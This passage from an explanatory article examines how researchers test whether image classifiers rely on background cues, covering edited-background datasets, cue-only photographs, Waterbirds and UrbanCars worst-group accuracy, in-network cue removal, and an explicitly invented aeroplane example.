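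Using a plain background comes closer to removing the cue. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto black, white and random-noise backgrounds and tested 35 models. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The drop includes any accuracy lost from cutting out the objects, because the comparison photographs are unedited.

### Twenty backgrounds for every class

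Agarwal and colleagues made their edited dataset, COVAR, with a generative model instead of cut-outs. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including zebra, dishwasher, submarine and great white shark. They used GPT-4o to come up with 20 backgrounds, such as a snowy landscape, a living room and a railway track. They then used Emu2, an image-editing model, to redraw every photograph with each background, producing 33,000 images.

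CLIP's ViT-B/16, choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet names, was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these images than on the originals. Its accuracy fell by more than 50 points for the alligator lizard, the slug and the water ouzel, but little or not at all for the chimpanzee, the sea anemone and the warplane.

Many of the errors seem to come from the new backgrounds. "Bullet train" and "freight car" were among the most frequent predictions for pictures with a railway track, and were always wrong because neither is one of the 33 classes. Using the heatmap method they had also applied to CounterAnimal, Agarwal and colleagues attributed 15.6% of the errors on the edited images to the background. The model's accuracy on these images was 52.2%, so such errors occurred on about 7.5% of them. That is well below the 23.78-point fall in accuracy, although the method misses errors caused by the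 loss of a helpful background.

Damage from the editing could explain part of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues told Emu2 to keep the object intact, but a generative model can still blur a slug's tentacles or change a lizard's scales. COVAR's main result compares edited images with unedited ones, so it has no equivalent of Mixed-Same.

The variation between classes shows that editing does not harm every picture equally. The harm could still be large, since a slug may be easier to spoil than a warplane. The drop in accuracy also depends on the model. On the same barn spider pictures, accuracy fell by about 80% for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and by about 20% for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32 may rely more on the background, or its larger patches may make it more sensitive to damage in small objects.

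A better comparison would use only edited images. COVAR's backgrounds include a calm ocean, a hot desert and a savanna, so a researcher could compare sharks on the generated ocean with the same sharks on the other 19 backgrounds. Editing would then affect both sides, so the difference would better reflect the effect of the background.

### Strange scenes

Even a flawless edit can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, such as a dishwasher in the clouds. If a classifier fails on that image, the cause may be the strange combination rather than the missing kitchen. A counter group avoids this problem because all its scenes really occurred.

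Bersch and colleagues' main experiment provides some evidence on this. They measured how different two classes are by comparing the weights that ten ImageNet classifiers use for them. For classes $i$ and $j$ with weight vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$, the dissimilarity within one classifier is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

and they averaged the rescaled values over the ten. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly different classes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairs. All the images in this comparison were composites, and the decline persisted in all 35 models after the team controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. Cut-and-paste damage is therefore unlikely to explain it.

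Strangeness is harder to rule out, because a scene usually looks odder when the object's class differs more from the background's. However, on a minority of backgrounds, more often human-related scenes than natural ones, accuracy rose as the two classes became more different, which strangeness alone should not cause. A likelier explanation is that some backgrounds make the classifier favour classes similar to their own, and these compete most strongly with the correct class when the object is also similar to them.

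A researcher could separate the effect of removing the cue from the effect of a strange scene by choosing replacement backgrounds that are unusual but plausible. For example, a mountain bike could be shown in a garage instead of on a forest track. If accuracy falls as much with the garage as with an ocean background, the strangeness of the scene probably contributes little.

### The cue without the object

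Edited images and counter groups both contain the object, so neither can show that a classifier predicts "hummingbird" when there is only a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to test for this. It covers 100 cues, each from a different class, with 75 real photographs per cue. Two people checked that each photograph showed the cue but not the class.

The score is an AUC, the ranking measure used for the X-ray classifiers, and compares these photographs with ordinary test images of the class. For class $k$, let $P_k(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to $k$ on image $x$. The score is

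$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \Pr\big(P_k(x_{\text{object}}) > P_k(x_{\text{cue only}})\big)$$

where $x_{\text{object}}$ is a random test image of the class and $x_{\text{cue only}}$ is a random photograph of the cue alone. Neuhaus and colleagues average this over the 100 classes.

Suppose a classifier gives "hummingbird" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to four pictures of hummingbirds, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 to three pictures of feeders. The hummingbird picture has the higher probability in 9 of the 12 hummingbird-feeder pairs, so the score is 0.75.

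If every hummingbird picture gets 0.9 and every feeder gets 0.5, the score is a perfect 1, even though the classifier may label every feeder "hummingbird". A classifier that doesn't rely on feeders can also score below 1, because some hummingbird pictures are hard to recognise. It would help to also report the share of cue-only photographs that the classifier assigns to the class.

ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, scored an average of 0.803. A version trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, scored 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that bird feeders and flags have their own labels in the larger collection, so training on it penalizes a classifier for confusing them with hummingbirds and flagpoles. ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of the score. A Vision Transformer trained on the 1,000 classes scored 0.850, although its ImageNet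 accuracy was 81.1% and ConvNeXt-L's was 84.8%.

These scores do not estimate how often a feeder would cause an error in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers wrongly assigned it the class label. The network with the lowest score, 0.630, was one of the four and was also used to rank the candidate photographs. This probably lowered its score, but perhaps not by much, since a similar network that was not used in the selection scored 0.651.

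The cue-only test and the counter group can give opposite results. A classifier that predicts "hummingbird" only when an image contains both a bird and a feeder could get a perfect score on images of feeders alone and still fail on every hummingbird without a feeder. A classifier that needs only one of the two would pass the counter-group test and fail the cue-only test.

### Contradictory cues and worst-group accuracy

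Waterbirds is the usual test for contradictory cues. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that are accurate on average but fail on unusual groups. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each picture shows a bird pasted onto a water or land background, and in the training images the background usually matches the bird. The pictures fall into four groups by bird and background, and two of these are conflict groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

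Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. With $y$ for the class and $a$ for the cue, it is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{(y,a)} A_{y,a}$$

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested two ordinary networks after standard training on Waterbirds. The networks' average accuracy was 96.8%, but their worst-group accuracy was 75.8%.

Worst-group accuracy is usually lower than accuracy without the cue, because a contradictory cue supports a wrong answer. In the two-feature model, the difference was 26 points for the classifier that weighs the object and the cue equally.

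Taking the minimum lowers the figure further. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 100 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87% by chance. The minimum also reflects whether one kind of bird is harder to recognise on any background. Comparing the same kind of bird on land and on water avoids this second problem.

Waterbirds tests how a classifier behaves when the cue misleads it, which a counter group with a mixture of backgrounds cannot do. Every bird is on either land or water, so the dataset cannot show what happens when the cue is absent.

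Searching for the worst contradictory backgrounds can reveal severe effects. Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5% of their objects, at least one background made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background caused 52% of non-insect objects to be classified as insects. These figures describe worst cases, so they don't measure how often backgrounds mislead a classifier in general.

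Researchers also use worst-group accuracy to judge repairs. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error, while strongly limiting overfitting. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task. In Wang and Lu's Waterbirds experiments, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 91.0% and lowered average accuracy from 96.8% to 95.0%.

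### Removing a cue inside the network

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu studied what happens when a researcher removes a visual cue partway through an image classifier's computation. The subtitle's claim that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" refers to this kind of removal. It does not mean that a classifier relies on snow in a picture that never contained any.

They ran the same network on two versions of a picture, one with the cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they took the internal values at the cue's location in the first run and replaced them with the values from the second. The rest of the network then continued as usual. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

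$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the score of the predicted class on the original picture, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ is its score on the picture without the cue, and $z_c^{(l)}$ is its score after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8.0 with a water background and 5.0 without one. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, it has removed 90% of the background's effect, so $W_l$ is 0.9. If a replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1.

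In 86% to 93% of the picture pairs, replacements at the cue's location stopped removing most of the cue's effect after a certain point in the network. This point was typically 57% to 66% of the way through, by which time information about the cue had spread to other locations. The percentages apply only to cues that noticeably affected the prediction, because Wang and Lu excluded the others.

A method that blocks part of an image only in the network's late layers can therefore miss much of a background's influence. Agarwal and colleagues' heatmap method avoids this problem because it blocks the chosen patches at every layer.

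Wang and Lu also tried editing the cue out of the picture before classification. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds from 98.1% to 93.0%. Predictions for the edited pictures also differed from those for the cue-free reference pictures, and this difference was 36% as large as the one caused by the cue. Wang and Lu conclude that removing a cue from the picture is not equivalent to removing its influence inside the network.

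That conclusion goes too far, because a network that receives only the edited picture has no access to the original. The remaining difference must come from the pictures themselves. The editing may have left traces of the cue, introduced artefacts, or filled the space differently from the reference. The result is better evidence that edits affect predictions than that classifiers retain a cue they were not shown.

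### Cues the filter does not know

A small gap on a counter group is evidence only about the cues on the filter's list. Suppose a filter removes pictures of aeroplanes with sky, but its list omits runways. A classifier is right on 95% of aeroplanes with sky, a runway or both, and on 65% of those with neither. If 90% of the aeroplanes without sky are on runways, accuracy on the counter group is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 65 = 92%. That is only 3 points below the accuracy on pictures with sky, although accuracy falls by 30 points when both cues are missing.

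In this example, filtering out one cue makes another more common. If 60% of the test images show sky and only a few of those also show a runway, runways are far more common in the counter group than in the full test set. A researcher can look for such substitutes by listing what appears more often after filtering, and can then filter or edit those out too.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) raised a related problem with repairs. They objected that earlier work assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut, when real classes often have several. Their example is ImageNet's volleyball class, which has both a usual background and an object that usually appears with the ball.

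Li and colleagues created UrbanCars, a dataset for which a classifier must distinguish two types of car body. It has 4,000 training images of each type, with labels for the background and for another object in the scene. In the training images, both the background and the object correlate with the type of car. The two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object combine to form eight groups.

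In Wang and Lu's tests, ordinary networks averaged 94.7% accuracy on UrbanCars, but their worst-group accuracy was 47.7%, about what guessing would give. Three methods developed for other tests raised worst-group accuracy to between 65.0% and 68.9%. Last Layer Ensemble, a method by Li and colleagues that deals with several cues at once, reached 72.1%.

Li and colleagues report that, on both UrbanCars and ImageNet, reducing reliance on one cue increased reliance on others. This is plausible because, in UrbanCars, the second object still predicts the type of car after a method reduces reliance on the background. Using the object then improves the network's predictions more than it did when the network could also use the background.

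Lower accuracy alone does not prove such a shift. As Alavi's linear model shows, a repaired classifier may do worse on cars with a misleading object simply because a helpful background no longer offsets the object's effect. The direct test changes only the object in a picture and measures how far the score for the correct type of car falls. If the fall grows from 1.0 before the repair to 1.8 after it, the classifier has come to rely more on the object, but if it stays at 1.0, the lower accuracy has another cause.

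### An aeroplane in four tests

A classifier that recognises aeroplanes might rely on the sky. A researcher could test this in four ways:

- compare real photographs of aeroplanes with and without sky
- replace the sky in the same photographs with plain grey
- show the classifier photographs of empty sky
- replace the sky with open sea, which usually accompanies ships

Both edited versions need a control like Mixed-Same, so the researcher also pastes each aeroplane onto the sky from another aeroplane photograph and measures losses relative to accuracy on these control images. The table gives invented results for five classifiers, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

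| Classifier | Loss on real photographs without sky | Loss on grey | Empty skies labelled "aeroplane" | Loss on open sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 2% | 35 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 60% | 3 |
| D | 2 | 15 | 2% | 30 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1% | 25 |

Classifier A does badly on real photographs without sky, but editing the sky out of photographs that have it makes almost no difference. Its 20-point loss is probably due to other differences between the two groups of photographs. For example, aeroplanes in hangars may be partly hidden. If so, comparing photographs in which the aeroplanes are equally visible should shrink the loss.

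Classifier B relies on the sky. Grey backgrounds lower its accuracy nearly as much as real photographs without sky do, and sea backgrounds lower it more because the sea is also a cue for ships. Since B rarely labels an empty sky "aeroplane", it must use the aeroplane's shape as well.

Classifier C seems to work in every test that includes an aeroplane. It fails only on pictures without one, which would matter to someone searching an archive for photographs of aeroplanes.

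Classifier D's small drop in accuracy on real photographs is misleading. The aeroplanes without sky may stand on runways, an unlisted cue that replaces the sky, or they may be larger and easier to recognise. Editing the runways out of those photographs would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy falls much more than it does on control photographs that are edited but keep the runway, the classifier was using the runways.

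Classifier E does not need the sky to recognise an aeroplane, but open sea leads it to a wrong answer. A list of cues for aeroplanes would not include the sea, and reducing the classifier's reliance on the sky would not fix this error.

COVAR provides part of such a test for one real class, warplanes. CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost little or no accuracy on this class, averaged over the 20 backgrounds. That fits classifiers A and C, but it does not rule out E, because a 25-point loss on one of the 20 backgrounds would add only 1.25 points to the average loss. Separate results for the ocean background would show whether the model behaves like E, and tests on photographs of empty sky would show whether it behaves like C.
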